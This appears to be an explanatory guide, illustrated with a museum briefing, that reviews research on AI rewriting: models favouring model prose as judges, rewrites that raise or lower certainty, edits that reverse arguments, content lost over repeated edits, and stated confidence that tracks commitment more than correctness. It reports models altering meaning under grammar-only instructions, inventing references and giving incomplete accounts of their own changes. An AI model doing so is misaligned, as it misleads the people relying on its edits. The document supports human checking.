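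Human readers found the polished versions easier to read, although the model reviewers had rated the defensive versions as clearer. Four PhD students in computer science read GPT-6 Astra's two versions of 20 paragraphs, each student seeing only one version of any paragraph. On a seven-point scale, the polished versions scored 5.75 for ease of reading and 2.55 for effort, compared with 5.05 and 3.60 for the defensive ones. The students rated the authors' apparent certainty at 4.35 out of five in the polished versions and 3.38 in the defensive ones.

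Four readers is a very small sample. The model reviewers also had instructions to consider whether claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which partly explains why they rewarded narrow claims. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to the museum's situation, because people and models assessed two rewrites of the same paragraph. In some reviews, models called GPT-6 Astra's text too cautious but still scored it above the polished version.

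### Asking a second model

An obvious remedy is to have a different model compare the versions. Whether this helps depends on whether each model prefers its own writing or all of them prefer model writing in general. Żatuchin tried to separate the two using data from Laurito and colleagues' *AI–AI Bias* (2025). In that experiment, five models described products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between a model's description and a person's. Żatuchin calculated

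own-model premium = average share when a model judges its own text − average share when it judges another model's text,

where the share is how often the judge picks the model-written description over the human one. Because every model judged every other model's text, the differences between good and bad writers, and between generous and strict judges, cancel out.

Across all three kinds of text, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. The general preference for AI text was much larger. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Using a different model as the judge would therefore remove the premium at most, and the general preference would remain.

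Żatuchin used models that all predate 2025, and his data could not reliably reveal a premium of less than about three or four points. He also runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should take that into account. The other studies he reviews have mixed results. In one set of 20 judges, eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down, and several studies found that judges favour models from the same family by 3 to 12 points. A model from another developer is therefore a slightly better choice, but its approval is still weak evidence that a rewrite improved the prose. In Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 74.7% of overall verdicts and with the experts on 60.6%.

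Any model's second opinion can also depend on which version comes first. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and their records include the model's chosen position for 27 sets of comparisons. The model picked the same position both times for 40% of the items in the median set and 84% in the worst. A staff member who asks only once, with the rewrite always second, can't tell whether the model prefers the rewrite or the second position. Asking again with the versions swapped reveals a preference for position, but it doesn't correct for the shared taste for model prose.

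### Polishing more than once

GPT-5.5 refined each of the 50 abstracts in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* ten times, and the researchers measured each round's change as

change = (characters inserted, deleted or replaced) ÷ (length of the longer version).

With the model's randomness set to zero, the first round of edits changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. An abstract typically stopped changing after two or three rounds. At the normal setting, the edits shrank by about 60% a round towards a floor of roughly 0.7%, mostly small changes to phrasing and punctuation. The researchers suggest stopping when two rounds in a row each change less than 2% of the characters and change the word count by less than 3%.

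Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether the abstracts had improved by comparing the original, the first revision and the tenth for 10 of them. It chose the tenth all 10 times and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and style. No people read them. Because model judges tend to favor model writing, a unanimous result was likely whether the abstracts had become better or only more like a model's prose. The staff member can use the stopping rule only to tell when another round would be pointless.

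Those abstracts stabilised under a prompt that told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences alone. Liao and colleagues had four models criticise a paragraph as a peer reviewer would and then revise it to answer the criticism. Over three rounds, the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length, and the number of unsupported qualifications per paragraph rose for all four models.

### What model judges do notice

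Model judges can still detect bad prose. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged five famous passages, by Morrison, García Márquez, Woolf, Fitzgerald and Orwell, each in several ways. DeepSeek R1 then scored every version out of ten, five times. Doing all the damage at once lowered the score by 5.6 points on average. Breaking up the sentence structure alone lowered it by 2.8 points, and replacing the author's voice with neutral prose lowered it by 2.3.

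Smaller changes barely affected R1's scores. Replacing precise words with common ones, such as "spiteful" with "mean", lowered them by 0.4 points, and removing imagery lowered them by 0.6. The first museum rewrite made both kinds of change, so a judge that reliably detects severe damage could still pass it. R1's written reasoning often cited exact word choice as a strength, yet its scores hardly changed when the exact words were replaced, which is a reason not to rely on a judge's explanation of its verdict. Moëll had no human readers for comparison, and people might not have minded the simpler words either. R1 also recognised many of the famous passages, which may have raised the scores of altered versions that were still recognisable.

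*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks even more favourable. GPT-5.5 and 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise compared 10 pairs of research reports written by an automated system, with five people judging each pair. The model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Its choice matched the majority's on 8 of the 10 pairs.

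Part of this gap is arithmetic. When five experts split three to two, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs agree, but a judge that sides with the majority agrees with 3 of the 5 experts. A judge that usually follows the majority will therefore agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. The interval around the 68% also runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%. Artiles and colleagues asked about the quality of research in reports that were all written by AI, so their result is weak evidence of whether a model can judge an edit to a person's paragraph. The result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model judge was good at ranking AI systems against each other.

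A short program can count some features of style, so they don't need a judge. Li and colleagues counted such features in their work on "slop", the common name for fluent but low-quality AI text. They had Qwen3.5-27B continue stories by well-known authors before and after training it on a model judge's scores.

| Feature | Human authors | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
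| Average sentence length (words) | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Spread of sentence lengths (standard deviation) | 12.6 | 6.4 | 14.8 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Judge's score (human = 10) | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Training raised the judge's score a great deal and made the average sentence much longer than in human writing. Adding a reward for matching the human counts brought the average down to 19.7 words, but the score stayed at 8.2, so sentence length apparently had little effect on it.

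Counts like these help spot possible problems, but they are a poor definition of quality. The human writers here used more dashes than the model did, even though many people treat dashes as a mark of AI writing. The fair comparison is with the writer's own earlier work. In the museum's case, this takes a minute by hand. The original paragraph has sentences of 4, 29, 12, 23 and 8 words, and the first rewrite has sentences of 29, 21 and 10.

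### Expert and lay readers

Since model judges are unreliable here, the staff member has to choose people to judge the rewrite. None of these studies gave the same text to experts and lay readers, so what follows is partly judgment. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on non-experts' preferences inherits those people's limits, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Experts can be swayed by polish too. Zhao and colleagues warned theirs in writing not to give too much weight to surface fluency.

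Experts don't always agree either. In Zhao and colleagues' study, they agreed on 86% of overall verdicts, but on only 64% of verdicts about structure and 56% about how well citations supported the claims. The paper states that experts agreed more consistently than model judges about structure and about suggestions for further research, but its results table shows the opposite, with the two model judges agreeing about 74% of the time on both. Models that share a taste will agree more often than people with different tastes, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the models are better judges.

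Experts can tell when an omission was deliberate or a caveat adds nothing, but they also fill gaps from their own knowledge, often without noticing. The PhD students in Liao and colleagues' study answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, including the one they found harder to read. A trustee who isn't used to research prose might have missed the point.

A lay reader can say where they stopped following the text, but not whether a caveat was necessary. For the museum's summary, the staff member could show the paragraph to the finance officer and to someone from the front desk. The finance officer can say whether the rewrite left out anything important. The person from the front desk can read it once, put it down and say what the museum wants from the board. If they answer "to think about some repairs", the rewrite has failed, even if it scores well.

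### Comparing the versions

Before asking for a rewrite, the staff member should save the original where the model can't overwrite it. After three rounds of revision, people tend to compare the latest version with the previous one and miss anything lost in the first round.

Next comes the fault. "Improve this" gives the model permission to replace anything it finds unlikely. The original paragraph does have a fault, which is that the leaking roof appears before the building it belongs to. The request can say exactly that:

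> The paragraph below mentions the roof before the building. Fix that, leave every other sentence as it is, and keep the paragraph to 85 words or fewer.

If nobody can name a fault, the paragraph doesn't need a rewrite.

The staff member then puts both versions on a page without marking which is new, and reverses the order for some colleagues. Hiding this matters for people as well as models, because a colleague who knows that the boss wrote version 1 will read it differently. If no colleague is free, a model in a new conversation can compare the versions instead, provided the staff member tells it to judge them by the named fault and runs the comparison in both orders. If the model prefers the same version both times, that is a reason to look at the passage again, but given the evidence on model taste, it shouldn't override a reader's judgment. A preference that changes with the order should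 be ignored. It may be more useful to ask the model what version 1 contains that version 2 lacks, since it can answer that from the text.

After that, the staff member goes through the changes one sentence at a time. A rewrite usually arrives as a block, and accepting the block means accepting nine changes to get one. The first museum rewrite did solve the problem with the roof, by mentioning the ropeworks before its repairs. The staff member can take that and refuse the rest:

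> Of the 212 Harbour Street residents who answered our survey, 161 said they would visit a second site, and the primary school has already asked which day we could take classes. The old ropeworks, where the site would go, lets in the rain and needs £1.4 million of repairs before any cases go in. We are asking the board to spend our whole building reserve on these repairs.

The defensive version also included a useful warning that people don't always do what they say in a survey. The staff member can move it beside the visitor estimate, where the board will need it.

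Once the roof and the building are in the right order, the fault is fixed and the rewriting can stop. The model will usually offer another rewrite, and may describe the paragraph as somewhat informal. If a trustee or a colleague gets stuck on a sentence, that is a new fault and worth fixing. No experiment has tested this whole procedure, and it takes longer than accepting the rewrite, so it makes most sense for passages that people will read closely. In a ten-page briefing for a busy board, that may be only the first page.

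## Checking that a rewrite kept the meaning

Suppose page 6 of the museum's briefing contains this sentence:

> The survey suggests that about a third of visitors might return within a year.

The staff member asks the model to tighten the page, and the sentence becomes:

> A third of visitors return within a year.

The rewrite is shorter and easier to read, but it has lost three qualifications. "The survey suggests" identified the source of the claim and showed that the evidence fell short of proof. "About" marked the fraction as approximate. "Might" showed that the return visits were possible but not yet observed. A trustee who sees only the rewrite could take a third of last year's 90,000 visitors and add 30,000 return visits to the forecast.

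The staff member has to compare the new page with the old one to find the change, because nothing on the new page contradicts the sentence. The comparison shows only whether the two versions make the same claims, so it won't catch a false claim that appears in both.

### Shifts in certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models make changes like this. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, either paraphrasing each one or adapting it for a different audience, as a New York Times report or as plain language for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. It judged each pair in both orders.

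If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

shift = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original).

A positive shift means the rewrite is more certain than the original. Belem and colleagues use the term *certainty distortion* for the share of rewrites with any shift, up or down.

| Task | Lowest distortion | Highest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a scientific finding | 37.5% (GPT-5.4-nano) | 64.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
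| Rewriting a finding as news | 44.3% (GPT-5.4-nano) | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Paraphrasing a radiology sentence | 24.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 38.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Simplifying a radiology sentence | 12.5% (GPT-5.4-nano) | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |

The paper's headline figure of 75% comes from the news task, where some models swapped cautious verbs for stronger ones such as "discovered". When human journalists wrote up the same findings, they changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases. The journalists had different aims and information, so the comparison is rough.

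Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific text, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on radiology text. The models were most likely to strengthen hedged sentences. Four of the five strengthened between 50% and 75% of the least certain scientific findings, so a sentence with "suggests", "about" and "might" in it is likely to come out more certain.

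Larger models were not reliably better. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4-nano. The paper's figures imply that Opus 4.7 strengthened more findings than it weakened, while GPT-5.4 weakened about 31% and strengthened only 15%. The GPT-5.4 result is consistent with the unsupported qualifications Liao and colleagues found in other GPT models. Someone checking a rewrite should therefore look for caution the model has added as well as caution it has removed.

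Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase their own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the shift came in the first pass. With radiology sentences, the upward shifts kept accumulating, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened rose from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. Radiology sentences contain about three times as many hedging words, so a model has more of them to remove or weaken, though the researchers don't claim that this is the cause.

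In another test, on whole documents, the five models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of claims in academic abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% in radiology reports. At those rates, a rewrite would change the certainty of about 1 to 10 of the briefing's 40 claims. However, nobody has properly checked this test's method against human judgments.

In a check on single sentences, 129 people judged which of two sentences was more certain, and they often disagreed (their agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts tracked the group's average better than a typical individual's did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. Many of the shifts are evidently small enough for reasonable readers to dispute. The general shift toward greater certainty is better supported than the verdict on any one sentence.

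Instructions reduce distortion somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from raising certainty more often than they lowered it. About 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty, with increases and decreases roughly equal, so a trustee who acts on a single sentence could still be misled.

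### Edits that change the argument

A rewrite can also change a text's position, as when the museum's request for money became a matter for the board to consider. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from a study in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and about half of that group had it write much of the essay.

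The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 34 in every 100 essays by heavy users would be. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to rely on the model, and people without a strong opinion may have been happier to let it write, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Heavy users said the essays sounded less like them but were about as satisfied as everyone else, so a writer's satisfaction with a draft is a poor test of whether it still says what they meant.

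The same researchers then tested editing, which is closer to the museum's case. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each and the student's own second draft. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the first drafts under several instructions, including to make minimal edits and to correct only the grammar. To measure the change, the researchers represented each draft as a point, with drafts of similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even under the minimal and grammar-only instructions.

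This kind of measurement also picks up changes of wording, so a large movement doesn't prove that a claim has changed. In one of the paper's examples, a student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps" from the second. This reversed the comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. The edited text is still grammatical, and someone skimming it would probably approve it.

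The models in these tests also had the expert's comments, and might have interpreted the ones about content as permission to change the argument. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments reduced the drift towards a common style and content. But it is another reason to keep a grammar request separate from remarks about the argument.

### What repeated edits do to a document

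Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage over a longer series of edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and computer code. It avoids the usual difficulty of deciding what a correct edit looks like by pairing each edit with its reversal:

1. The model receives a real document and an instruction. For a charity's accounts, the instruction might be to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense.
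2. In a new session, the model receives the result and the reverse instruction, in this case to merge the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the final document with the original. If the model made no mistakes, the two should match.
4. The model repeats this with other pairs of edits, each starting from the previous result, until it has completed ten round trips, or 20 edits.

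The comparison ignores harmless differences. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives the scores for four of them, with 100 meaning the content was intact. The last column shows how many runs had at least one round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

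| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

On average, the three best models lost about 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost about 50%. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled with almost no loss.

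About 80% of the total loss behind these averages came from a few large drops rather than gradual decline. Many round trips left the document almost intact, and then a single one lowered its score by 10 to 30 points or more. Carefully checking the first few edits and finding nothing wrong is therefore little assurance that the next one will be sound.

Weaker models tended to delete material. The strongest models more often altered it, which is harder to spot because the document keeps its length and structure. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more harm than local ones.

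When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by another 6 points on average (3 for GPT-5.4). Such tools let a model change one line and leave the rest untouched, but the models often wrote out whole files anyway. The tools were basic, and a well-designed editing product could do better.

Scores fell as documents got longer. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. A ten-page briefing might come to 6,000 tokens, and at that size GPT-5.4 scored 98.7 after two edits and 72.3 after 20. Removing unrelated files from the conversation raised its final score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8, so the staff member should paste in only the pages that need editing.

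The museum shouldn't read the 25% as a forecast for its briefing, because people don't normally split a board paper by topic, reassemble it and repeat such edits ten times without checking the result. The scores after two edits are a closer guide, though they also come from demanding tasks. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a deliberate stress test of delegation with little human checking. It says the test doesn't measure a model's overall ability, whether it completed the task or whether users were satisfied, and that commercial systems can add checks that the researchers' simple set-up lacked.

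Newer models probably score higher, since the final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. *DocOps* (2026), a later test with a different design, still found that performance fell substantially when a model had to track many dependent changes and preserve a document's structure. A higher average score also doesn't show how often rare, large errors occur, and their frequency matters more than the average to someone with a single briefing.

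### Following exact corrections

Once the staff member has found a lost qualification, they can tell the model to put it back. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* reports how reliably 19 models carry out complete and accurate corrections. A model wrote a short text to a specification, such as an exact word count with certain names or phrases included. A program then listed every remaining fault, for instance that the text was 12 words too long and lacked one required phrase. The model had up to eight attempts to fix the faults.

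The average success rate ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, but several other large commercial models scored only about 70% to 76%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The staff member can therefore expect exact corrections of this kind to work with either of the two strongest models, but needs to check each correction when using others.

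Of the failed attempts to meet an exact length, 84.8% included a draft identical to an earlier one, and the more a model had repeated itself by the fourth revision, the less likely it was to succeed afterwards. Deleting the earlier conversation often stopped the repetition in two small models, but it raised their success rates by only 10.8 and 5.0 percentage points. If the model returns the same faulty sentence twice, it is quicker to correct it by hand.

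A program can check all of these specifications by counting. A rewrite of the sentence about returning visitors could contain "survey", "third" and "year", meet its word limit exactly, and still say that the survey *shows* that a third of visitors return. The near-perfect scores show that strong models can keep required words, but not that they will preserve the sentence's meaning.

### Evidence that rewriting preserves content

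Huber and Niklaus (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *CLEAR*. They asked models to improve argumentative texts and concluded that the meaning did not change. Some of the texts came from the same collection of self-driving-car essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used, so the two papers disagree about very similar texts. Huber and Niklaus examined ten rewrites from each set of texts by hand and found that the main model, a version of Llama 3.1, kept the overall structure and seldom added or removed large passages. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewrite 79% of the time.

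Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. The 57 automatic measures in *CLEAR* include tone, coherence and the depth of a text's rhetorical structure, but none measures whether a particular claim survived, so a rewrite could reverse a comparison and score just as well. The paper's own results also contain some warning signs. The number of sentences classified as supporting reasons fell by about five to nine per self-driving-car essay, although some of those reasons may have survived inside merged sentences. When an original cited references, the model sometimes invented more. The models tested are fairly old, and the sample reviewed by hand was small.

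In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), models rewrote claims from scientific papers and were told to preserve the meaning. Four researchers judged 282 rewritten claims and found 81.8% consistent with the originals. The rate was lowest, at 74.5%, for rewrites meant to make the claim more convincing to reviewers, and highest, at 90.0%, for those that only added one decorative word. The researchers didn't always agree about which claims had changed in meaning.

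Nearly one in five of the altered claims changed meaning, and the judges did not see any claims edited only for grammar or fluency. For those edits, Wu and colleagues had 11 models check the claims against a table or figure from the paper, and the rewording made little difference to the models' answers. This is encouraging, but a model would also give the same answer if it failed to notice that a claim's meaning had changed.

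In one of their examples, the original claim was that 46.6% of participants had a primary school education, 9.4% drank alcohol and 13% smoked. When asked for a more cautious tone, the model added "approximately", "about" and "roughly" before the three figures. The numbers stayed the same, but the rewrite changed the meaning by presenting exact results as estimates.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Rewriting usually keeps the topic, the structure and most of the claims, but occasionally changes a claim significantly. A reader who wants only the gist can rely on the rewrite, but the museum's board will vote on particular numbers and conditions, so the staff member has to find any claims that changed.

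### Protecting the details

The saved original now becomes the master copy, and the staff member compares every later version with it.

Before asking for the edit, the staff member lists what must not change. This obviously includes numbers with their units, dates, names and quotations, but also negations, words of caution ("about", "might", "suggests"), comparisons ("more than", "outweigh"), conditions ("if", "before", "unless") and words that limit who or what a claim covers. For a ten-page briefing, it's enough to mark these in the passages the board will rely on. Here is part of the list for the paragraph about the ropeworks, checked against the first rewrite.

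| Item | Original | First rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £1.4 million, the whole reserve | £1.4 million, the entire reserve | Kept |
| Who answered | 212 Harbour Street residents | 212 survey respondents | Lost that they live nearby |
| How many | 161 | 76% | Rounded from 75.9% |
| What they said | They would visit | They were interested in visiting | Weaker |
| Condition | Repairs before any cases move in | Repairs before the site can open | Changed |

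That rewrite removed the fact that the people who answered live in the neighbourhood, so the board no longer learns the point of the survey. A reviewer who checked only the numbers would have missed this.

The request can include the list:

> Correct the spelling, grammar and punctuation on this page. Keep every number, name, quotation, negation and comparison exactly as it is, and every word of caution such as "about", "might" or "suggests". Don't add any words of caution. If a sentence is unclear, list it separately and leave it unchanged.

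Asking for small edits also makes the result easier to check. *RLDE* (2026) presents an editing system that can make only small, defined changes. The system scored 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4. Of its edits, 12.4% were unnecessary, compared with 22.1% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored slightly higher for overall quality (4.6 against 4.4), so some of its freedom to make other changes was useful. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might show a smaller difference.

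When the edited page comes back, the staff member runs a *diff*, a mechanical comparison that finds the words both versions share in the same order and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. Word processors usually offer this as a "Compare" command. For the sentence about returning visitors, it would mark six words as deleted, "The survey suggests that about" and later "might". A person can see within seconds that those words contained all three qualifications.

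A diff shows every changed word, including changes a reader might miss because the new sentence reads well. Asking the model what it changed can't replace the diff, because its summary can leave something out. Asking a model whether the two documents match can't replace it either. Laban and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a judge and found that its ratings agreed only loosely with their detailed comparison.

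A diff doesn't show whether a change matters, and it can miss a change in meaning when the wording stays the same. If the model moves a paragraph, for example, a sentence beginning "This figure" may now refer to a different number. The staff member should therefore read a sentence or two on either side of anything that moved. If the diff marks nearly the whole page, the model has rewritten the text rather than edited it, and it is usually easiest to reject the result and ask for a narrower edit.

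The protected items need a separate search because people skip things when they read a long diff. The staff member can search for each number and name in the edited version, then count the negations in both versions. If "not" appears nine times in the master and eight times in the edit, somebody should find the missing one. The change may be harmless (perhaps "not open" became "closed"). Quotations have to match the master character for character, and the source check covers whether the master quoted the source correctly.

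A short program can do much of this searching. *LEDGER* (2026) used fixed rules, with no language model, to check that cross-references in an edited document still had a target, that key terms stayed consistent and that section numbers were in order. An assistant that can run code could write a similar program for the museum to list every number that appears in only one version. The staff member should ask for the program's output, not the assistant's description of it.

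A model can help with the doubtful sentences that remain. In Belem and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini did reasonably well when it had one pair of sentences and one question, a much easier task than comparing two documents. The staff member can copy a pair from the diff into a new conversation, label the sentences A and B, and ask which states its main point with more certainty, or whether there is no clear difference. They should then swap the labels and ask again. If the answers conflict or the model's choice seems wrong, the person who knows what the survey found should decide.

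One editing pass is normally enough, but even that carries much of the risk, since most of the shift in scientific findings came with the first rewrite. If the page needs another pass, the staff member should copy the accepted changes into the master and give the model that version. This keeps the rejected edits out of the text and limits the next diff to new changes.

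## Reading what a model says about its own certainty

Rewriting the briefing without changing its claims leaves the false ones in. The museum's staff member has 40 claims and one afternoon to check them, so they might ask the model how sure it is of each claim and start with the doubtful ones. The model replies that it is 95% sure of the date the ropeworks closed and 90% sure that a similar museum's second site drew 60,000 visitors in its first year, and it gives a percentage for each remaining claim.

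The model generates these percentages the same way it generated the claims, so "I am 90% sure" doesn't mean that it has checked anything. The number is informative only if about nine in ten of the claims that this model rates at 90% turn out to be right. Nobody can tell that from a single claim, because it is either right or wrong.

### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. To measure it, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the *calibration error*. The *Brier score* treats each answer separately:

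Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who expects to be right 70% of the time gets the best expected score by saying 70%, so the measure rewards honest numbers.

The staff member mainly needs to know what to check first, and that depends on *ranking*, or whether the model gives wrong claims lower stated confidence than right ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

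Suppose eight of ten claims are right and two are wrong. The table shows three ways a model might rate them.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 99% for the right claims, 95% for the wrong ones | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 95% for the right claims, 20% for the wrong ones | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1 |

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in deciding what to check. If 36 of the briefing's 40 claims are right, a model that says "90%" for every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't show which four are wrong. A badly calibrated model can be more useful for this purpose. Suppose a model checks ten claims and gives 99% to the eight that are right and 95% to the two that are wrong. It is badly overconfident, and its Brier score is worse than that of a perfectly calibrated model that says 80%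 every time, but a user who checks the two claims with the lowest numbers will find both errors.

### Scores on test questions

To compare models on calibration, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were spatial puzzles or multi-step calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something that only a person on the spot could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options and honestly saying 25% gives an expected Brier score of

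0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer's 0.105. The difference is smaller than the models' variation between runs, and one volunteer with a minute per question is a poor guide to how people in general would do. The Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, and Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right while the volunteer got 70.5%. The volunteer still had the lowest calibration error of all, at 0.053, compared with 0.069 for Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini.

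Within each family, larger models generally scored better. GPT-5 scored worse on its low reasoning setting (0.141, where lower is better) than on its standard and high settings (0.117 and 0.121). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, came last with 0.367, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may score differently. The test also used multiple-choice questions, so its results may not apply to a briefing.

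A model can be worse calibrated on one kind of task than another without being worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured both for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Sonnet rated its answers after giving them, its calibration error was 0.077 on trivia and 0.472 on logic puzzles, but its ranking scores were about the same (0.703 and 0.695). GPT-5.4 was worse calibrated on maths than on trivia, but its ranking score was higher on maths (0.751 against 0.606). With a ranking score of 0.7, a model gives the wrong answer more confidence in about three in ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so a list sorted by confidence is at best a rough guide to which answers are right.

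The models usually gave more useful numbers after answering than before. Sonnet's ranking on maths rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791, but on logic puzzles it fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Kale also had native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, write 201 questions about local events. Calibration held up fairly well on standard questions translated into Marathi but was much worse on the local ones. This matters for the museum because much of its briefing is about one street and one building.

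### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may be measuring something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, with no mention of any further step. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted each outcome:

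gap = ranking score for the later choice − ranking score for correctness.

In four non-reasoning models, stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, with ranking scores between 0.51 and 0.68. It was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, by a median of 0.13 when models chose from a labelled scale and 0.20 when they gave a number. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100, although none of the four models got even half of the questions right.

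Kumaran also looked at the probability each model internally assigned to its chosen option, which a chat user normally can't see. This probability predicted correctness better, with ranking scores between 0.62 and 0.80, and its median gap was close to zero.

A confidence threshold alone doesn't explain the gap. If a model commits to an answer whenever its confidence passes a threshold, confidence will predict commitment better than it predicts correctness, even if it is a genuine but noisy estimate. But when Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything it shared with the internal probabilities, the remainder still predicted commitment, while its relationship to correctness fell almost to chance. The wider pattern also appeared in four reasoning models.

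A model's decision to commit to an answer carries some information about whether the answer is right, since every model output "I don't know" more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by about 3 to 22 percentage points. But if a percentage mostly reflects the model's readiness to put an answer forward, it adds little about the 40 claims in the briefing, because the model already put them all forward when it wrote them.

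### Where confidence sends the checking

How much this matters depends on how the errors are spread across the ratings. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions, three times each, about an invented set of financial documents. He designed each question to take two to five linked look-ups, though he hasn't shown that every look-up is necessary. One version of the folder held only the relevant documents, and the other also held many irrelevant ones.

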